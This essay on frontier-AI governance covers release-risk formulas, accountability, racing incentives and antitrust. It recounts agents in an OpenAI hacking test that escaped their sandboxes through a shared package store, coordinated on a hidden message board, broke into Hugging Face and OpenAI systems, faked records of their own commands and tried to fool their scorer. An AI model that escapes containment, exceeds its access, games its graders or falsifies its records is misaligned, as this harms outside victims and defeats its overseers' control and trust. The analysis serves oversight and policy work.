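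The idea spread quickly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic in adopting such frameworks, and traces parts of the California, New York and EU laws to those frameworks. But in February 2026, Anthropic largely dropped its own promise to pause. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky supported the change and now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now relies on arguments it finds reasonable and on its own judgment that the benefits of a release exceed the risks.

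People disagree about whether this broke a promise. Karnofsky's 2024 paper had suggested an escape clause for a developer whose less careful rival was about to overtake it. But one commenter on his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic employees had never described the original promise as depending on what rivals did. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix of commitments related to competitors and a section on external review of the company's risk reports.

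People may also change their minds about a tripwire once a model reaches it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that in 2020 many people would have chosen deceptive behavior by an AI as a reason to pause, and that models have since behaved deceptively without causing a pause. The claim about 2020 is a guess. Still, a developer can rewrite its own tripwire when it becomes inconvenient, but not one set by a legislature.

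### The release threshold

A simple formula shows how low a risk must be to justify a release. Let *p* be the probability that the model causes serious harm, *B* the benefit if it is safe, and *H* the loss if it is not. The expected benefit of release is (1 − *p*) × *B*, and the expected loss is *p* × *H*. Release is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which is the same as saying

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

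Suppose a safe model would bring benefits worth 10 and a dangerous one would do damage worth 1,000. The threshold is then 10/1,010, or about 1%. Now suppose the company would bear at most 100 of that damage, because it can lose no more than it is worth. If it considers only its own losses, its threshold is 10/110, or about 9%.

| Losses counted | *B* | *H* | Release if *p* is below | Expected value if *p* is 5% |
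|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 10 | 1,000 | About 1% | −40.5 |
| The company's only | 10 | 100 | About 9% | +4.5 |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. But they show how a founder and the public can both understand the same evidence and still disagree about whether to release a model. If an evaluator put the risk at 5%, the founder would have reason to release it and the public would have reason to object.

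Insurance could widen the gap by further reducing the company's loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, although insurers are adding exclusions as claims increase.

The example is unfair to founders because it assumes the company keeps the whole benefit of 10, when much of it would go to customers and others. If the company kept only 1, its threshold would be 1/101, again about 1%. A cap on losses makes a company too willing to take risks only if its share of the benefit is larger than its share of the harm. But competition also makes companies more willing to take risks, since holding back may seem pointless if a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model.

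The threshold also determines how good a test has to be. Suppose the risk is 5% before testing and safe models always pass. The company in the example would release the model at that risk without testing. If half of all dangerous models also pass, a pass lowers the risk only to about 2.6%, which is still too high for the public. To bring it below 1%, the test would have to catch more than four in five dangerous models. That is harder if a model recognizes the test and behaves well during it.

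The formula reduces harm to a single size and compares releasing a model with never releasing it, although the alternative is often to release it later, which has some drawbacks. It also treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equivalent to a large chance of a modest one. Many people would reject that equivalence if the enormous loss were irreversible.

### Measuring a risk and accepting it

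Evaluators can help estimate *p*, but only within limits. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One example was whether a low dose of radiation, 150 millirems, would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Testing this directly at the usual 95% confidence level would take about eight billion mice. Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers can estimate it from the failure rates of parts, but they cannot prove they have thought of every way a reactor might fail. Checking the estimate directly might mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

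In a letter to *Minerva*, the journal that published the essay, a reader proposed separating questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. Questions about AI also differ in how far science can answer them. Britain's AI Security Institute found out in a few days of testing whether GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended simulated network. The question of whether a model will turn against its developer at some point during years of use is much more like the reactor question, though better methods may reduce the uncertainty.

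Deciding whether to accept a risk is different, because more data would not settle it. Weinberg's example was the supersonic airliner. Scientists could study whether extra sunlight causes skin cancer, but whether to build the plane on the evidence available was a question of values. Where people disagree about values, he wrote, "the process of decision must be political". He thought scientists had a duty to tell the public clearly where their knowledge ended.

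The values enter the formula mainly through *B* and *H*. An evaluator cannot test how many scams a new medicine is worth, or whether harm to strangers should count as much as harm to customers. Governments have mostly avoided answering such questions. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. California's law, for example, specifies a size of harm but no acceptable probability of it. Companies have been no clearer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy at the time 0% both for stating its risk tolerance in numbers and for consulting the public or regulators about what that tolerance should be.

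Sam Altman came unusually close to answering in October 2026, when he told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he would not give up those benefits for a guarantee of no major hacks, misuse or scams, but that he would not accept catastrophic risk. The position is consistent, because the formula allows a risk of up to 50% if the possible loss is no larger than the benefit, and the threshold falls toward zero as the loss grows.

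Altman was less clear about where the line falls. *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he had told Fortune he would not accept a 10% chance of AI killing people this decade, and that OpenAI would never take such a risk. That rules out 10% but leaves open whether 2% would be acceptable. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives other founders' estimates of the probability of doom as 10% to 20% for Elon Musk and 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei. Those figures exceed both thresholds in the table, although they concern AI as a whole and not the release of one model.

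The main objection to Altman's remark is that the choice isn't his to make. Austin writes that nobody elected Altman to make it, and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favored pausing AI development and data center construction to put safeguards in place. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, rejected the idea that "a handful of tech oligarchs" should decide for everyone else. His state had just asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails approved by a third party, which would put the burden of proof on the company. But unless a law or the court told the third party how much risk to allow, another unelected body would be making the choice DeSantis doesn't want Altman to make.

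Altman may also be right that restricting access to AI too severely would shut people out of its benefits and of control over their own future. In *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that he called letting a single lab hold the technology for safety's sake "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Anthropic replied that the rules it proposes would apply only to frontier models. Voters might well side with Altman, and a legislature could then write into law a high tolerance for scams and a very low one for catastrophes. Evaluators would then at least know what level of risk they were testing for.

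## Accountability: who answers when an AI system causes harm

AI will cause some harm at any level of risk a society accepts, and someone should have to answer for it. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a board. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Rost breaks this into information, debate and judgment, and asks whether each works in practice.

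In Rost's view, all three work for medical devices that use AI. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews the devices, collects reports of harm, holds advisory hearings and can order a recall. Accountability is weaker for the risk-scoring software that American judges consult in sentencing, because its developer can keep the method secret and no forum regularly makes anyone justify its errors. Several jurisdictions have restricted or dropped such tools, though.

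People often use other words as if they meant the same thing:

- Transparency means that outsiders can see what happened. A company that publishes a frank report is transparent, but it may still owe nobody an answer to a follow-up question.
- Responsibility means having a duty or having caused an outcome. An engineer can be responsible for a bad decision that nobody ever asks about.
- Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty. It is one possible consequence, and it can come without an explanation, as when a company settles a lawsuit or mandatory insurance pays the victim.

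### From the first notes to the break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it did not plan to release. Copies of the models worked as agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that each require a working attack on flawed software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards and ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. But the agents could fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory, and they learned to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

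The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left each other notes in Artifactory during training and reached the internet | An internal team, around May 26 | The message board stayed in use |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory during an ExploitGym run | Incident responders, who traced suspicious network activity to the run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
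| July 4–7 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Incident responders, who found the administrator-level break-in | Took Artifactory offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Built a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on July 16 | Asked Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
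| July 19–21 | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool | Stopped the tests, connected the two attacks and disclosed its role |

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents at any time before July 8, and they had at least three chances to see why they should. The decision of June 27 is the hardest to defend, because by then the responders had worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July, the leaders of incident response did not know the message board existed. In fairness to the on-call staff, a hacking test produces suspicious traffic by design, and they knew of no outside victim. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

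Some precautions would have been fairly easy. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI could also have used a tool it recommends to its customers, in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier actions. In preliminary experiments after the attack, the tool flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI checked.

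Hugging Face could only defend itself. No American law gave an outsider the power to halt an internal test, and an outsider with that power would still have needed to know about the message board. Until July 16, only OpenAI's own management could have questioned anyone, and its leaders did not know enough to do so.

### What the investigators found

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents on the message board sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agent had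 faked part of the record of its own commands, always on a small scale.

METR also corrected OpenAI's account, which describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This is more serious than stealing the answers to one test, because a model that learns to deceive its graders could undermine many others. The agents joined in the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks.

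METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's plans to fix the problems. METR therefore explained what the agents did, but not why staff let the June run continue. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. A commenter on the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as plane crash investigators.

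A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly saw the incident as an early warning of one way humans could lose control of AI, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. The panel noted that no human directed the individual steps, and that the agents rebuilt their message board within days of OpenAI wiping it. It concluded that stopping this attack gives no assurance that people could control more capable systems. That seems right, but the fact that no human directed each step should not settle who answers for the steps, because people at OpenAI chose the tasks, switched off the safeguards and let the June run continue.

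After July 20, OpenAI shut down the research model's whole family, stopped all training of the model on July 25 and began rebuilding its research network. It now monitors its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company also admitted that its training may have reinforced some of the behavior behind the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. By late September it had announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. OpenAI made these substantial corrections by choice, so they don't show that anyone could have required them.

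### Lawsuits and the missing federal response

In August a coalition of state attorneys general, among the first outsiders to demand an explanation, wrote to OpenAI with questions about the attack. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a press release from the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, describes the model as one OpenAI had "released". The model was an internal prototype, and the mistake shows how little information the officials had.

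On September 29, eleven weeks after the attack ended, the nonprofit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first lawsuit over it. LASST sued in its own name rather than as a class action, arguing that the incident had diverted its staff and resources. It wants a court order barring OpenAI from accessing other people's computers without authorization and from unfair business practices that threaten serious harm (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

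LASST relies partly on a California law, in force since January 2026, under which a company that developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST still has to prove the rest of its case. The state's computer crime statute covers people who access a system "knowingly", so LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers either knew or were willfully blind. What the responders understood on June 27 could matter a great deal, although the break-in at Hugging Face came two weeks later. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

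California filed its own suit on November 16, four months after the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and seeks money and a court order to stop the risky conduct. Bonta blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

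OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. The company has a point. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three break-ins at outside organizations, and later a fourth, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. But the victims are harmed however common the problem is, and if OpenAI could be excused on these grounds, so could every other developer.

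Florida wants the most drastic remedy. In June, before the attack, it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT's alleged dangers to the public (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). On September 28 it asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion cites the Hugging Face attack and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) adds that most of the incidents examined so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. OpenAI's spokesman defended more or less the arrangement Florida wants the court to end, saying that safe development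 "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

A lawsuit can meet all of Bovens's conditions. Each side can demand documents and testimony, both must argue before a judge, and the judge can order a remedy. A trial might establish who decided what on June 27, unless OpenAI settles first. But judges answer the legal questions put to them, and a judge could rule that OpenAI broke an unfair competition law without saying how a laboratory should test a dangerous model.

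After the break-in, the federal government produced a voluntary accord and a task force, but it does not appear to have penalized OpenAI. That looks odd next to its treatment of Anthropic, which had to switch off two models in June over only a suspected weakness in their safeguards. The European Commission has gone further by demanding information from OpenAI under a law that allows fines.

### The Medicare portal

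In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Walker and Lotz note that Florida also cites the breach.

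In the Australian case, accountability failed at the first condition. The victim was a government with ministers, a parliament and investigators, but for about three months none of them could question OpenAI because they didn't know about the incident. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected its own intruder and told the public within days, so others could ask about it. If the agent in Australia had done serious damage, officials would have lost those months when they could have been limiting it.

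Such a delay has two possible causes, which need different remedies. If a developer doesn't know what its agents have done, a duty to report will achieve little until the developer also has to monitor them. If it knows and waits, a short deadline and a large fine might be enough. The reporting deadlines in California and New York address the second problem much better than the first. Neither state's law is written to ensure that a foreign government learns of the harm.

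### How the three groups compare

Founders, lawmakers and evaluators all answer to somebody, but the penalties and the delays differ a good deal.

| Group | Answers to | For what | Possible penalty | How late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and executives | Boards, investors, courts, regulators | Breaking the law, harming others, losing money | Dismissal, damages, court orders, fines | First suit 11 weeks after the Hugging Face attack; a judgment could take years |
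| Lawmakers | Voters, and courts that can strike down a law | Their whole record, in a single vote | Losing office | Up to two years in the US House, six in the Senate |
| Independent evaluators | Funders, readers and the developers that admit them; ministers, for a public institute | The quality of their work | Lost access, funding or reputation | Whenever a missed danger comes to light, if it does |

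On paper, founders are more accountable than lawmakers or independent evaluators. Several bodies can question them, and some can impose heavy penalties, but founders control most of the information those bodies need. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who can dismiss the chief executive are mostly insiders or people chosen by insiders.

Lawmakers answer to the most people, but nobody can sue them for failing to pass a law, and voters rarely punish inaction on a single issue. A voter has one vote to judge a representative on taxes, war, health care and AI, so a member of Congress who ignores AI can still win comfortably. Blame is also hard to assign. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill has not passed even though OpenAI and Anthropic support it, and almost every member can point to someone else who held it up.

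The November elections are a partial exception, since concern about AI seems to have helped the Democrats. But voters who punish a party may remove the members who worked for a bill along with those who blocked it. Attorneys general are easier to judge because one official decides whether to sue and gets the credit or the blame. This may be partly why states have acted on the Hugging Face attack and Congress has not.

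Evaluators face few consequences for missing a danger. If a laboratory's outside assessor overlooked the next message board, it would suffer some embarrassment, or perhaps none if the agents never attacked anyone. But an assessor that criticizes a company too harshly may not be invited back. METR acknowledges this in a footnote to its investigation. It says that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that its worry that a tough report might discourage future invitations affected some of its judgment calls during editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions and took no fee, though it accepted about $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models.

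METR deserves credit for the footnote, but an evaluator with a legal right of entry would not have needed to write it. METR has called for companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would give forums better information, but it would not make anyone answer for an evaluator's mistakes.

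### A name on every decision

OpenAI attributes the advice of June 27 to "on-call response staff". That would not satisfy Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want every consequential decision to have a named owner who has the authority to make it and can explain it afterward. Before anyone acted on a decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who made the decision, and whether it could still be reversed. The company would add the results later. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. Only the supervisor would see the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object without harming their careers.

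If OpenAI had worked this way, a manager would have had to personally sign off on continuing the June run. That might have alerted the leaders who did not know about the message board. This seems a better argument for the proposal than punishment, because the June failure happened mainly because information did not reach the people in charge.

Companies could use the named owner as a scapegoat. June 27 was a Saturday, and whoever was on call would have been easy to blame. But firing that person would not have fixed the problems others had created by giving the agents impossible tasks, letting many workloads share one set of credentials and running the tests without the controls OpenAI uses in its products.

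Rosenbacke and colleagues anticipate the objection. They want owners senior enough that naming them matters, and records that cover the earlier choices as well as the final one. A review would judge the decision by what people knew at the time, so someone whose reasonable choice turned out badly could use the record as a defense. They admit that this reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. People with too much to lose pick whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients, and a complex failure cannot always be traced to one person. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in the idea being adopted.

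They are probably too optimistic in thinking that a single laboratory could begin keeping and publishing such records next week, at modest cost. A signed record of an overruled warning is what a plaintiff's lawyer hopes to find, and OpenAI now faces several plaintiffs. Casper and colleagues described how companies already avoid writing dangers down for this reason. A laboratory that voluntarily kept honest records would take on a legal risk that its rivals avoided, so the practice probably needs a law that applies to all of them.

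Rosenbacke and colleagues would also give every AI agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, an expiry date and only the permissions it needs. The expiry dates and narrow permissions look useful even if named ownership doesn't work. Ownership is harder at the scale at which laboratories now work. OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR, and METR's own investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. With a named owner, a court or regulator would at least know whom to question, but the owner of that many agents might not know what they had done.

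## Speed and caution

Courts and voters mostly judge decisions about AI after harm has occurred. Preventing harm requires acting earlier, and the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why that is difficult. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, businesses and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

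Frontier AI has some features of both stages. Researchers still disagree about why agents behave as they do, but Anthropic alone has already committed about $900 billion, mostly to computing. Collingridge's advice was to prefer choices that are easy to correct. A company following it would offer a new model from its own servers for a while, where it can shut the model off, before publishing weights that it cannot recall. The advice is less useful if the first serious mistake is irreversible.

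### How long things take

| Process | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's releases from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra, with GPT-6 Astra in between | Late June to mid-November 2026 | Under five months for two steps |
| Anthropic's three latest internal models | August, September and November 2026 | One or two months apart |
| AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra before release | November 10–13, 2026 | Four days |
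| Transluce's assessment inside OpenAI | From early December 2026 | Six weeks |
| California's SB 53, from bill to law in force | January 2025 to January 2026 | One year |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement against frontier developers | April 2021 to August 2026 | More than five years |

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic has not released any of the three internal models, and the November model scores well above the company's best public one. Anyone who follows only public releases is therefore some months behind.

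The European Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed. The first draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators had to add them while the technology was changing. California took only a year to pass its law, but that law is much shorter and requires less of developers.

The gap may be growing. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI does more of the work. Kornbluh wants Congress to give regulators firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect if they miss one, as it did for hazardous waste. A framework from Senator Mark Kelly would give federal agencies six months to publish safety standards. Such deadlines would speed up agencies but not Congress, and a default rule could be out of date by the time it took effect.

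Rosenbacke and colleagues ask each laboratory to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. A laboratory could do this without slowing down or revealing anything about its models' abilities. If the building time kept falling and the checking time did not, outsiders would at least know that checking was falling behind.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose a company could release a model now or spend *m* more months on safety. Let *D* be the benefit lost with each month of delay, *H* the harm a disaster would do, and Δ*p* the amount by which the extra work lowers the probability of disaster. Waiting is worthwhile if

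Δ*p* × *H* > *D* × *m*.

Suppose *D* is 1 and *H* is 1,000, so a disaster would wipe out the benefits of 1,000 months. If three months of work lower the probability of disaster by half a percentage point, the delay avoids an expected harm of 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 and forgoes 3 in benefits, so it is worthwhile. If they lower it by only 0.2 points, the delay is a mistake because it avoids an expected harm of 2 and still forgoes 3.

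A delay can pass this test and still be too long. Suppose most of the half point comes from the first month's work, when researchers fix the obvious problems:

| Months waited | Total fall in probability | Expected harm avoided | Benefits lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 points | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.45 points | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 points | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Two months is the best choice here, because waiting a third month avoids only 0.5 of harm, at a loss of 1. With these figures, waiting another month is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability by more than 0.1 points.

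The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

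In the example, a one-year delay gives up 12 months of benefits, so it is justified only if it lowers the probability of disaster by at least 1.2 percentage points. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. If he is right, the year would need to remove only about an eighth of the risk, and even less if human extinction is worse than losing 1,000 months of benefits. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1% could not justify the delay with these figures, even if researchers used the year to eliminate the risk. Much of the disagreement over speed and caution is probably about the size of the initial risk, which nobody can measure.

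### The case for speed

The first argument for advancing AI quickly is that a delay would postpone its benefits. Even Amodei, who is asking for a slowdown, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Patients can die waiting for a cure when AI development slows, just as they can when regulators take longer to approve a drug. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds scientific discovery, new businesses and defense against cyberattacks to the benefits, and calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". If these hopes are realistic, *D* is large.

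A second argument concerns foreign rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that pausing AI would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies caught up, the delay might not lower the probability of disaster, and could raise it if the new leaders were less careful. Waiting would then fail the test even if it had no other drawbacks.

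This argument is stronger against a long halt than against a delay of a few months, which a country with a clear lead can take without losing it. A delay would probably also somewhat slow laboratories that copy the leader's models. Kornbluh writes that Chinese laboratories have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models. Rivals can sometimes agree, too. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to 1987, when Washington and Moscow agreed to open missile sites to each other's inspectors, though counting missiles is easier than inspecting a training run.

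The third argument is that people learn about a technology by using it. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* takes its title from Sam Altman's description of OpenAI's future. Laboratory tests can't anticipate everything millions of users will try, and developers can often correct small failures before they become large ones. Amodei's bacteria comparison partly supports this view, because researchers could not have studied today's problems on the models of 2023. But learning from use requires someone to notice the failure and act on it. About six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff first saw agents leaving each other notes. People must also still be able to make a correction after the failure.

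Altman fears that caution will concentrate power, and in *Our principles* (2026) he warns that a "small handful of companies" could end up holding it. The same concern applies to slowdowns, since one agreed among the leading companies might help them stay in the lead. Safety rules do not have to have this effect, but there is a real risk that they will if those companies write them.

### Why companies may race against their own wishes

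Suppose two companies must each choose whether to slow down or race. Each would rather both slow down than both race, but each would do best if it raced while the other slowed down. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise without greed or bad faith, and a public statement that everyone would like to go slower does not change the payoffs.

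If racing now carries a penalty of 2 when detected, and the probability of detection is *q*, the expected penalty is 2*q*. If B slows down, A gets 4 − 2*q* from racing and 3 from slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 − 2*q* from racing and 1 from slowing down. In both cases, the penalty changes A's best choice only if *q* is greater than one half.

Rules therefore deter violations only if someone can detect them and a penalty follows. A larger penalty can make up for weaker checking, up to a point. If the penalty is ten times the gain from a violation, the chance of detection need only exceed one in ten for the violation to be a losing bet on average.

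The game may be too pessimistic, because real companies meet repeatedly. Each can promise to slow down for as long as the other does, and the threat of a renewed race then acts as a penalty, though this also depends on noticing when the other speeds up. The payoffs may also be wrong. If racing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because a disaster would hurt the winner too, each company would prefer to slow down once it trusted the other to do so, and would need reassurance more than the threat of a penalty.

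After an agent escaped its sandbox in September, OpenAI unilaterally suspended work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A pause after an accident does not show that a company would accept a slower pace for years while its rivals went ahead.

### The September calls to slow down

In his essay, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for a slowdown. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

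He did not ask companies to stop training. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since begun to do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

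Altman agreed, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis said the direction was right but the details still needed work. Employees of several laboratories, including senior staff, had pressed for something similar in July, when they signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort. Their complaint fits the payoff table fairly well.

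In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but objects to letting him set the pace. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and about to go public, so a slowdown could have protected its lead. This conflict of interest gives the public a reason to want someone else to set and check the limits, but it is only a weak reason to think the limits are unnecessary, because companies that were behind also endorsed the idea.

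### The antitrust suit

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they filed in federal court in Northern California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that the chief rivals in AI agreed to progress more slowly than they would if they competed, so customers get less for their money.

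The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They object to private agreements, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" control its safety. He and Amodei seem about equally worried about AI, but they disagree over who may act on that worry.

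The suit reveals a weakness in the race game, which counts only the companies' payoffs. In that game, two companies that fix prices are in the same position as two that agree to slow down. Each gains if both show restraint, but each is tempted to cheat, and an enforcer who punished cheating would help them at their customers' expense. A slowdown differs from a cartel only if it benefits people outside the companies, and the companies are poor judges of whether it does.

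American courts have been unsympathetic to the argument that competition is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense. But antitrust plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and companies may lawfully reach similar conclusions on their own. Hassabis's comment about the details may help the defendants because it suggests that nobody had settled them.

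Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them. A statute that set the limits itself would be safer still, because the companies would be obeying a law. In November, Amodei proposed that such a law require risk assessments, tests and audits, and put evaluators inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from becoming complete, and govern the pace of frontier development more broadly.

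### OpenAI's proposed limits

A limit needs something to measure. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). During pretraining, the first and longest-established stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that was not in its training data. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next, then

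log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*.

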